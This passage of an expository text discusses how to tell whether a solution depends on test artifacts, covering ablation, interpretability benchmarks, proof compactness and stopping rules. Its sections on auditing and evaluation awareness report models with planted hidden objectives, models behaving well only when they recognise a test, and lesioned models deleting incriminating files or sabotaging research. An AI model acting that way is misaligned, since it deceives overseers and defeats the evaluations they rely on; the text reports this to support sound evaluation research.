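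Brown's neuropsychologist has incomplete but true knowledge, whereas belief in the Donkey Kong transistor is false, and the same kind of mistake can produce a wrong verdict on a solution. Suppose clamping one neuron makes the maze robot fail only in the maze with a lamp. An experimenter might call this the lamp neuron and conclude that the robot follows the light, but the neuron may instead handle sharp left turns, which may occur only in that maze.

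### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They deliberately added cues that a model could use as shortcuts. In the hand X-rays, for example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every picture of a child before puberty, so that a model could recognise this group from the tag alone. The other cues were vertical stripes and a blurred background.

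To check that a model relied on a cue, they ran an ablation in reverse. They added the cue to pictures that lacked it and that the model had put in another class, then counted how often the model switched to the class associated with the cue. They called a model "spurious" if it switched more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

They then tested whether three kinds of explanation method could distinguish these models. One kind produces importance maps, like the ones that had made the Pong agents look sound. On pictures with the tag, the maps for both spurious and normal models highlighted it. The table gives the results for the dog photographs. Each number is the similarity between a map and an ideal map that highlights only the tag, and the researchers count anything above 0.75 as high.

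| Type of importance map | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

With the simplest method, the maps even made the model that ignored the tag look more reliant on it than the model that used it. A likely reason is that tags have sharp edges, which such maps tend to highlight whether or not the model uses them. Scores differed more on the hand X-rays, ranging from 0.65 to 0.81 for models that relied on the tag and from 0.46 to 0.61 for those that didn't. But without a normal model for comparison, a score of 0.6 would still be hard to interpret.

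The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it. A second kind of method, which measures how much a model's answer depends on a given concept, raised fewer false alarms and detected the tag and the stripes, but the user has to name the concept first.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Some saw explanations and some saw only the model's predictions. Among people who had not been told about possible planted cues, the median rating for a model that relied on such a cue was 3 with any of the three explanation methods and 4 with none, so the explanations made them a little more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. Among those who had been told, only the users of the concept method rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

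*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a follow-up paper, proposes a way to compare all types of explanation method on cues the user does not know about. It disputes the pessimistic conclusion, arguing that some methods may detect such cues.

None of these experiments tested lesions, but lesions have the same weakness. The reverse ablation, which only required pasting a tag onto some pictures, sorted the models extremely well because the researchers already knew about the tag. An ablation can expose a dependence on any feature the experimenter thinks of removing, but not on other features.

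### Known subnetworks and a planted objective

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a set of small transformers trained so that a chosen subnetwork does the task and the other parts have no effect on the output. Researchers can then score a method for finding subnetworks by counting the connections it identifies correctly.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark, mostly uses ordinary language models, whose true subnetworks nobody knows, so it scores a proposed subnetwork by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. A second track tests how well methods locate where a model stores a particular variable. On that track, features from sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into many directions that people try to label, did no better than single neurons.

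*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known exercise of this kind for a whole model. Researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to do whatever it believed the scoring models used in training would rate highly, even where users would not want it. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it through some mix of examining internal features, searching the training data and questioning the model. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and failed.

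Those three teams did much better than the 200 people rating dog classifiers, who mostly looked at pictures someone else had chosen. The teams knew they were auditing a model for something, could design their own experiments, and could search the data used to plant the objective. Each team combined several techniques, so the exercise cannot show how much they would have found with lesions alone.

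### Many explanations that pass the same tests

A subnetwork that reproduces the behaviour perfectly may not be the explanation, because other subnetworks can reproduce it too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate subnetwork. One network had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

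"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" reports 85 subnetworks that each compute XOR with everything else removed. Reading the neurons in a subnetwork as logic gates is also ambiguous, because the gate depends on which outputs count as "true". Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. It is an OR gate if the threshold for "true" is 0.5, and an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5. These choices multiply from neuron to neuron, and the average subnetwork had about 536 consistent readings, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

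Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. XOR, for example, can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". A match counts as perfect if replacing a neuron's signal with its signal from another input always changes the network's answer in the way the algorithm predicts. This is a strict test, based on the same idea as causal scrubbing. They tried two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

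The number of explanations grew with the network. With two neurons per layer, the median network had 38 explanations by the first route and 8 by the second. With five neurons per layer, it had 910,000 and 3,700. Training a network on more tasks at once, up to about four, reduced the number, but no network had only one explanation by the first route. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one either. A search found 3,209 working subnetworks in the last few layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones.

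These are toy networks, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, and large language models may behave differently. The researchers add that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales has to show why.

Non-uniqueness matters less for judging whether a solution is legitimate than one might expect from these numbers. If two explanations predict different behaviour on some new input, the experimenter can try that input and discard one of them. If they predict the same behaviour on every input that will occur in use, the verdict doesn't depend on which is true. An experimenter can test whether the maze robot relies on the lamp by switching the lamp off, without deciding between 45,543 accounts of the robot's neurons. Non-uniqueness does undermine the argument that a solution is sound because one subnetwork reproduces its behaviour and contains nothing suspicious, since another subnetwork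 may pass the same test and look quite different.

### Three questions

To decide whether a solution is legitimate, an experimenter has to answer three questions:

1. Does the solution depend on something that belongs to the test and not to the task?
2. Will that thing be present in use?
3. Would the task's author accept success gained in this way?

Ablation answers only question 1. Question 2 requires facts about where the solution will run, and question 3 requires a person's judgement. A "no" to either of the last two is enough to make the dependence an artifact by definition. The table applies the questions to cases from earlier sections.

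| Solution and what it depends on | Belongs to the test? | Present in use? | Author accepts? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-and-poison networks: objects in strict alternation | Yes | No | No | Artifact |
| CoinRun agent: the coin is always at the far right | Yes | No, if coins can be anywhere | No | Artifact |
| SIMCoV without boundary checks: a small test grid | Yes | No, on larger grids | No | Artifact |
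| Program patch that deletes a feature: no test uses the feature | Yes | No | No | Artifact |
| NERO wall-climbers: a bug in the game engine | Yes | Yes, until someone fixes it | No | Artifact |
| ADEPT with all data sent through shared memory: how GPU threads wait for one another | No | Yes, on similar GPUs | Yes | Legitimate |
| Pong agents: the opponent's paddle follows the ball | Yes | Yes against the built-in opponent, no against people | Depends on the use | Depends on the use |
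| Thompson's tone discriminator: one corner of one chip, near room temperature | Yes | Only if that chip stays in similar conditions | Depends on the use | Depends on the use |

The Pong agents illustrate the last two rows. If the aim is a high score in that particular game, the paddle will always be there, and watching it is a clever way to cope with a flickering ball. If the aim is an agent that can play Pong against anybody, the same dependence is an artifact, even though the ablation result is identical. Similarly, Thompson's circuit would be a good component for a single instrument in a heated laboratory but useless in a product that ships on thousands of chips.

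The wall-climbers show why question 3 is needed as well as question 2. The bug would also have been present in use, but players wanted the robots to learn to go around the walls. Adebayo and colleagues mention a more serious case from medicine, a model for detecting hip fractures that based its decisions partly on which type of scanner had taken the picture. A hospital might keep using the same scanners for the same kinds of patients for years, so the cue could keep working. A doctor would still reject it, because she wants to know about the bone and already knows which scanner she used.

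Question 3 can also rule out a solution that doesn't depend on any quirk of the test, such as the evolved lens system with one absurdly thick lens. The thickness isn't strictly an artifact, but nobody who wanted a lens would accept the design.

### Lesioning a model's recognition of a test

A language model that recognises when it is being tested is the hardest current case for these questions. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of internal signs of this recognition, which appeared on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of problems in a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, its safety score depends on an artifact.

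The problem has already made some results unusable. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of scenarios from the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (the report published with the model) because the model had often remarked that it was being tested, according to a passage quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment for the same reason.

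A model's recognition that it is being tested is something inside the model, so an experimenter can try to lesion it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives the most detailed account. The researchers chose 14 directions in the model's internal activity that they thought might represent the idea "this is a test". Ten were sparse-autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences in the model's activity between paired sentences, such as one saying that the assistant is being tested and one saying that it is having a conversation. The researchers steered the model away from each direction at every word and counted how often it misbehaved. The main test was a set of honeypots, which are scenarios that let the model serve its own interests by, for example, deleting incriminating files.

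| Test | Intact model mentions being tested | Intact model misbehaves | Most misbehaviour after a lesion | Older model, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Good behaviour on the honeypots depended partly on recognising the test. Even the most damaging lesion left more than 90% of the good behaviour intact, and most lesions raised misbehaviour by 5 points or less. As a control, the researchers steered the model along ten random features at the same strength. This produced no misbehaviour, so the increase was not a general effect of disturbing the model.

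An earlier version of the same model, from partway through training, was more sensitive to lesions, which in some cases raised its misbehaviour above the rate of Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that the improvement during training probably came partly, but not entirely, from better recognition of tests.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these figures. A rate of 0 in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% (the usual rule of thumb is 3 divided by the number of trials), so one or two bad runs out of 50 on the sabotage test are weak evidence that the lesion did anything. The researchers also chose the steering strength by hand to make the effects as large as possible without making the model incoherent, left out garbled transcripts, and reported the maximum over 14 directions, all of which tend to exaggerate the effect.

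In one transcript, the lesioned model deleted the files without any of the reasoning that normally precedes misbehaviour. Anthropic suggests that the model may have switched to doing whatever the scenario invited, or that the lesion may have somewhat damaged its ability to reason. A direction might also represent both the idea of a test and the idea of behaving ethically, in which case the lesion would have removed some of each. The researchers think this is unlikely because their paired sentences do not mention good or bad behaviour, but they can't rule it out.

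Steering away from "testing" and towards "having a conversation" may both remove the model's suspicion and supply the false information that the situation is real. This would be spoofing in Li and Janson's sense, but it might be what the experimenter wants, since the goal is to learn how the model would behave if it took the situation to be real.

Other errors would make the effect look too small. For example, a lesion may stop the model from mentioning its suspicion without removing the suspicion. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic found signs of this in a later model, where steering reduced stated recognition but may have had little effect on unstated recognition.

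*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) checks lesions of test recognition by counting a particular marker, which its model produces more often when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Adding a line to the instructions that the scenario is not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero. Steering the model's internal activity worked less well. A line saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect than the denial, probably because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. At least in that model, a plain sentence may thus be a better lesion of test recognition than a carefully chosen steering direction.

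Results from other models vary:

- In work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research in 2025, removing the recognition reliably increased misbehaviour, according to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026).
- For Claude Opus 4.6, lesions led to modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, in the passage that thezvi quotes.
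- For Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, deception reportedly rose more sharply after this kind of lesion than in earlier models.
- *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found no increase in its measure of self-preservation in either of the two models it steered. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate of test recognition in the sample, 42.6%, and a low self-preservation score, 12.7%. Without a lesion, the researchers could not tell whether that low score was genuine.

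A lesion result from one model therefore does not reliably predict the result in another model, or even in the same model on another test. *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence in this field, recommends that researchers who make causal claims run an intervention, measure the model's general abilities before and after it, and add a harmless change as a control. Anthropic's ten random features serve as the control, but its filter for garbled transcripts only partly meets the requirement to measure general abilities.

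Even if all these measurements were perfect and a model's good behaviour depended on recognising a test, the second of the three questions would still be open, because the recognition might also occur in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes recognition triggered by the task from recognition triggered by the environment. If a model becomes suspicious because someone asks it to do something extreme, it would be equally suspicious of the same request in real use, so the test remains representative. If the file names made it suspicious because they look invented, that clue would be missing in real use.

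Claude Opus 4.6's suspicion that it is being tested shows signs of being both a legitimate mechanism and an artifact. Anthropic's card for the model describes it wondering whether it was being tested when a database was empty, which also happens to real users, or when it had to prove a theorem it believed to be false. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Anthropic also raises the possibility that asking "is this a test?" is part of how the model detects attempts at misuse, and would work just as well on a real criminal.

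Researchers can test the environment separately by building scenarios that look more like real use. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 compares three kinds of audit scenario with real coding sessions. Probes of the model's internal activity easily distinguished fully invented scenarios from real sessions, but could not distinguish scenarios derived from real sessions from the originals. However, when asked to rate how realistic each scenario was, the model gave ratings that did separate the derived scenarios from real ones. Probes may also pick up unrelated concepts, according to the card, so neither measure proves that the derived scenarios fooled the model. Testing the model in a scenario it takes to be real would still be the better experiment, because it removes the clue from the environment and leaves the model intact.

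Question 3 has a fairly clear answer here. Developers want a model that behaves well whether or not anyone is watching, so they would not accept good behaviour that depends on the model believing it is being watched. They would probably accept a model that is suspicious of any invitation to commit fraud and refuses it either way.

### How much a collapse should change the verdict

Because known-answer tests show that methods make mistakes, an ablation result should move an experimenter's opinion by a definite amount and no more. The amount can be calculated. Let p be the probability, before the ablation, that a solution's score depends on an artifact. Let a be the chance that such a solution collapses when the suspected feature is removed, and b the chance that a sound solution collapses anyway, perhaps because the changed scene is unfamiliar. By Bayes' rule,

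P(artifact, given a collapse) = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 30%, a is 90% and b is 20%. Out of 1,000 solutions, 300 have an artifact, and 270 of these collapse. Of the 700 sound solutions, 140 collapse. So of the 410 solutions that collapse, 270, or 66%, have an artifact. One collapse raises the probability of an artifact from 30% to 66%, but about a third of the solutions an experimenter would reject on this evidence are sound.

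A matched control reduces b because the experimenter counts a collapse only if removing the feature does much more damage than a matched change. If b falls from 20% to 5% and a stays at 90%, only 35 sound solutions are counted as collapsing, and the probability of an artifact rises to 270/305, or 89%. With the control, the experimenter may also miss a few artifacts, but even if a fell to 80%, the probability would still be 87%. Almost all the benefit therefore comes from counting fewer sound solutions as collapsing.

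| Probability of an artifact | Before the ablation: 30% | Before the ablation: 5% |
|---|---|---|
| After a collapse, without a control | 66% | 19% |
| After a collapse, with a matched control | 89% | 49% |
| After no collapse, without a control | 5% | 1% |

The right-hand column is for a suspicion that was unlikely before the lesion. Even with a control, a collapse in performance raises its probability only to about 50%. The Donkey Kong transistor is the extreme case. A chip from 1975 cannot contain a part made for a game from 1981, so the prior probability is zero and no lesion can raise it.

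The bottom row assumes that the experimenter removed the right feature. If the solution depends on a tag nobody has thought of, removing something else will not make it collapse, so the 90% no longer applies. The 5% is then the probability of this particular artifact, and the probability of some other artifact is unchanged.

Known-answer tests are also a natural way to estimate a and b. An experimenter could train some solutions with a planted dependence and some without, as Adebayo and colleagues did, then run the ablation on all of them and count the collapses in each group. If 40 of 200 sound solutions collapse, b is about 20%. The planted cases should resemble the real one as closely as possible, since a pasted tag may be much easier to detect than a dependence that arises during the search.

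A second, different ablation can strengthen the evidence as much as a control does. If each of two uncontrolled ablations has a 90% chance of making an artifact collapse and a 20% chance of making a sound solution collapse, and both cause a collapse, the probability that the solution is an artifact rises from 30% to 90%. This holds only if a sound solution that fails one ablation is no more likely than any other sound solution to fail the second. A network that breaks down on any unfamiliar picture will fail both even if its solution is sound, so the second collapse adds almost no evidence.

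## What an explanation costs and when to stop

A second ablation or a matched control makes a conclusion more reliable, but an experimenter could go on adding experiments for years. They take her time to study the results, and machine time that depends on how many combinations of parts she tests and how often she repeats each test.

### Counting the tests on Thompson's chip

Thompson's search tested each candidate for five seconds and had 100 cells to work with. If a lesion test also takes five seconds, clamping the cells in every combination of a given size takes this long:

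| What the experimenter clamps | Number of tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Each cell alone | 100 | 8 minutes |
| Every pair | 4,950 | 7 hours |
| Every set of three | 161,700 | 9 days |
| Every set of four | 3,921,225 | 227 days |
| Every possible set | about 10³⁰ | about 10²³ years |

The evolutionary run took 250,000 tests, or just over 14 days. An experimenter could lesion every cell, every pair and every set of three in less time, but not every set of four. If she tries both clamp values, 0 and 1, the sets of three alone take 75 days. The tests in the last row would be infeasible even if each took a nanosecond.

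A greedy search like Thompson's avoids testing every combination of cells. One pass over the cells takes 100 tests, as many as lesioning each cell on its own. Using such passes and some clamping by hand, Thompson clamped 68 cells at once, but he had no guarantee that the remaining 32 were the smallest possible set.

Thompson's own time mattered more than machine time. He writes that the search took none of it, because he worked on another project while it ran. The dissection did take his time, because he watched an oscilloscope for several minutes after some of the clamps. At five minutes per cell, checking all 100 cells this way would take more than eight hours.

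### Small losses take many more tests

Thompson ran his lesion tests longer than his fitness tests because an experimenter who misreads one lesion result leaves a working cell out of the diagram. During the search, the tests only had to be accurate enough that noise did not hide small improvements. A search can also tolerate some misjudged candidates, because it has thousands of generations to correct them.

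A standard formula gives the number of tests needed for each version of the solution, intact and lesioned:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 16 × σ²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the score from test to test, and δ is the smallest loss worth detecting. The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a loss of size δ. Because δ is squared, halving it quadruples the number of tests. The table assumes that each test takes five seconds and that σ is 1 point. It leaves out the tests of the intact circuit, which the experimenter runs only once.

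| Smallest loss to detect | Tests per lesion | All 100 single lesions | All 4,950 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16 | 2 hours | 5 days |
| 0.4 points | 100 | 14 hours | 29 days |
| 0.1 points | 1,600 | 9 days | 15 months |

Eight cells that each contribute 0.4 points, as in the earlier example of accumulating losses, are therefore detectable. But measuring the effect of lesioning every pair that accurately takes twice as long as evolving the circuit did.

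Testing more lesions produces more false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate, about five out of 100 useless cells would look necessary by chance. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of lesions. For 100 lesions, the correction raises the 16 in the formula to about 37. Fakhar and Hilgetag applied it to their Space Invaders network.

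For a robot that either gets out of the maze or doesn't, the variance follows from the success rates p and q before and after the lesion:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/(p − q)²

Detecting a fall from 95% to 65% takes about 24 runs of each version, and a fall from 95% to 90% takes about 430. An experimenter who runs each version 100 times can't tell a 5-point loss from bad luck.

Fakhar and Hilgetag's network had only 19 neurons, but their single lesions took about 36,000 games in all, and their Shapley values took about 1.1 million.

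An experimenter can run fewer tests by trying each lesion a few times and retesting only those with unclear results. In a simulator, she can also start the intact and lesioned solutions from the same random conditions, so that much of the random variation cancels when she compares them.

### Searching for the smallest subnetwork

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied whether a search can find the smallest sufficient set without trying every combination. Their paper, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, covers multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks made of successive layers of neurons, and shows that many of the search problems it examines are *NP-hard*. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a power of its size, such as n² or n³, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

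| Question about a network | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can some set of at most u neurons reproduce its answer to one input? | NP-hard |
| Can some set of at most u neurons reproduce its answers to all inputs? | Probably harder still |
| Can removing, or clamping, at most u neurons change its answer to one input? | NP-hard |
| Do some k neurons include at least one from every sufficient set? | NP-hard |
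| Does its answer survive the removal of any k neurons from a chosen group? | Hard in general, manageable if the group is small |
| Which neurons respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another? | Easy |
| Which sufficient set contains at least one neuron that it can't do without? | Easy for one input |

Adolfi and colleagues also considered methods that may return a set larger than the smallest sufficient one by a fixed number of neurons or a fixed factor, and methods that are only usually right. None of these makes the search tractable, and neither does keeping the network shallow. Counting the sufficient sets is intractable too, so nobody can expect a complete count for a large network like the one Méloux and colleagues made for their toy networks.

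The last row of the table describes what Adolfi and colleagues call a *quasi-minimal* set, which is easy to find. Suppose 100 neurons are in a line. The network gives its answer with all 100 working and presumably doesn't with none working. So if neurons are removed one at a time from the end of the line, at some point removing one changes the answer. Testing the first 50 neurons alone, and then halving the remaining interval each time, finds such a neuron in seven tests. The neurons up to and including that one are a sufficient set, which needs its last neuron but may not need the others.

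Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of automatic tools. One popular tool removes components one at a time and leaves each out if the behaviour hardly changes. It is fast, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal sets. Thompson's clamping program worked in much the same way.

In practice, these results limit what an experimenter can guarantee more than what she can do. They concern the worst case, and a particular evolved controller may be far easier to analyze. A network of 19 neurons has only 524,288 subsets, few enough to test them all if each test is quick. Versions of the problem for a single input can also be translated into SAT, a well-studied logic problem with solvers that often work well on large cases. The theory also mostly requires exactly the same answer, whereas an experimenter is usually content with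 a score that is close.

Trained networks might also have some structure that makes the search easy. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but say the evidence so far is against it, because current tools give unfaithful and inconsistent subnetworks. That evidence is fairly weak, since Miller and colleagues got very different scores for the same subnetwork just by changing how they replaced the removed parts. Even so, a subnetwork isn't necessarily the smallest just because a fast program returned it.

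### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

An experimenter who wants certainty can try to prove how well a solution performs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for 151 tiny transformers, each trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a network on all 64⁴ possible inputs (about 17 million) proves its exact accuracy, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Adding a fifth number would multiply the number of inputs by 64 and increase the work for each one.

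Understanding the network makes the proof shorter. The researchers found that each network pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. They then wrote proofs that rely on more or less of this explanation:

| What the proof relies on | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it checks every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.9% |
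| The network's division into three separate paths, and the unimportance of order | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also how attention grows with the size of a number | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The middle proof takes about four million times less work than the full check, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five points lower. The shortest proof reduces the work by only another factor of 16 and lowers the guarantee by 25 points. The networks are equally good in every row. The guarantee falls because a proof must cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues do this by replacing the unexplained parts with the values that do the most harm, which they call a *pessimal ablation*. It is the opposite of the optimal constant, one of the replacement values discussed earlier.

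Worst-case errors also compound. One matrix in the one-layer network is the product of several others, and replacing it with a simplified version causes a small error. When Gross and colleagues instead simplified each factor and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the error grew by orders of magnitude and the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up across layers, which would be a serious obstacle for networks with dozens of layers.

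These proofs are an inefficient way to measure accuracy. Running one of the networks on 10,000 random inputs would estimate its accuracy to within about a tenth of a point, with a small chance of being wrong. The proofs are more useful for grading explanations, because among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better. A vague or mistaken explanation therefore leads to a measurably looser guarantee. The AXRP interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025) introduces this research as a way to find out whether interpretability works.

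### Hours per explanation

For large models, the researchers' own time is the scarcest resource. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model from Anthropic, arrives at its answers. They built a substitute for parts of the model from 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, and graphed which features influence which on a given prompt. They then tested the graph with lesions and replacements in the original model. When the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph shows an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

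Anthropic's attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, though they say this figure is hard to make precise. Even in the successful cases, they explained only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic says that understanding one graph takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

If "a few hours" means three, and the unsuccessful prompts take as long as the others, each useful explanation takes about twelve hours. Prompts and reasoning in ordinary use can run to thousands of words. Even if the effort grew only in proportion to length, a text a hundred times longer would take 300 hours. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced software that lets anyone draw such graphs for several openly available models. Users don't have to build the tools themselves,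 but they still have to read the graphs.

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to dissect. In November 2025 OpenAI researchers described small language models trained with almost all their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the matching quotation mark, the subnetworks they isolated were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar quality. But such models need much more computation than ordinary ones of equal ability, so part of the work moves from analysis to training. The researchers also reported preliminary results suggesting that the method could be adapted to explain existing ordinary models.

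AI systems can also do some of the reading, but their explanations, like human ones, need checking against known answers. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave AI agents a language model with a planted objective, the same model that human teams had investigated. A single agent identified the objective in 13% of its attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. An agent that is usually wrong can still be useful if someone can test each of its suggestions with little work, for example with a single lesion.

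### Complete explanations or answers to questions

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for complete explanations. Supporters of complete reverse engineering point out that a partial analysis answers only the questions somebody thought to ask. If Thompson had stopped at the wiring diagram, he would have discarded the grey cells. In a language model, the most worrying mechanism may be one that nobody suspects and so nobody would ask about.

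Other researchers give more weight to the effort a full explanation takes. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from complete reverse engineering towards what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now starts from a concrete safety problem, tries the simplest method that might solve it, and judges the work by measurable progress on that problem.

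For someone who has to decide about a particular solution, the pragmatic side has the better case. Even for the tiny network that picks the largest of four numbers, Gross and colleagues' shortest proofs gave much weaker guarantees because the explanation was incomplete, and Lindsey and colleagues explained only a small fraction of a commercial model. Complete explanation is a reasonable goal for research, but a buyer who needs an answer next month can't wait for it. The worry about unsuspected mechanisms is still justified, and is a reason to keep monitoring a solution after the analysis ends.

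### A stopping rule

An experimenter should stop when none of the remaining explanations would change her decision. To check this, she lists the possible decisions, such as using, restricting or rejecting the solution, and notes which one each remaining explanation would lead to.

Suppose the maze robot has passed the lamp test and the mirror-image test, but we don't know whether it follows the left wall or compares the walls on both sides. If either method would get it through the warehouse, we can stop the analysis. If the warehouse has free-standing shelves, the difference matters, because a robot that follows one wall can circle a shelf forever. Even then, the simplest experiment is to put a shelf in the maze, which takes minutes and requires no knowledge of the neurons.

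Thompson's circuit also fits the rule. It performed worse on a second chip, which rules it out for mass production, and he and Layzell could call long-term misbehaviour unlikely. Neither conclusion required knowing what the slow process inside the circuit is.

When the surviving explanations do lead to different decisions, a small calculation shows whether the next experiment is worth its price. Let p be the chance that using the solution is a mistake, L the cost of that mistake, d the chance that the experiment would reveal it, and C the cost of the experiment. Ignoring false alarms, the experiment is worth running if

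p × d × L > C

Say there is a 10% chance that the robot depends on something missing from the warehouse, a failure would cost $50,000, and a $1,000 test catches 90% of such robots. The test is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × $50,000 = $4,500, so the engineer should run it. If the robot passes, the chance of a hidden dependence falls to about 1.1%. Another independent, equally good test would then be worth about $495, which is less than it costs, so she should stop. If a failure could injure somebody and she puts its cost at $5 million, that further test is worth about $49,500 and she should continue.

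### What to watch when the mechanism is unknown

The unexplained part of a solution may drift or meet untested conditions, so the experimenter should look for signs that appear before it fails. In Thompson's circuit, the output flickers only for tones between 1.6 and 4.5 kHz, so the circuit could be tested daily with tones of 1.5 and 5 kHz, just outside that range. If the output starts to flicker for either, the dividing line has moved, although the circuit still sorts the working tones correctly. Logging the temperature during each test would help to distinguish ageing from the effect of a warm room.

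A robot can record its sensor readings and raise an alarm when they fall outside the range it met in testing. An operator can monitor an evolved version of an existing program by running the slower original on one input in every thousand and comparing the results, which adds roughly 0.1% to the computing time. This catches common errors quickly but can take a long time to find rare ones. If the evolved program is wrong on one input in 10,000, the comparison will find about one error in every ten million inputs. An operator who can't tolerate errors that rare has to check more inputs or keep the original.
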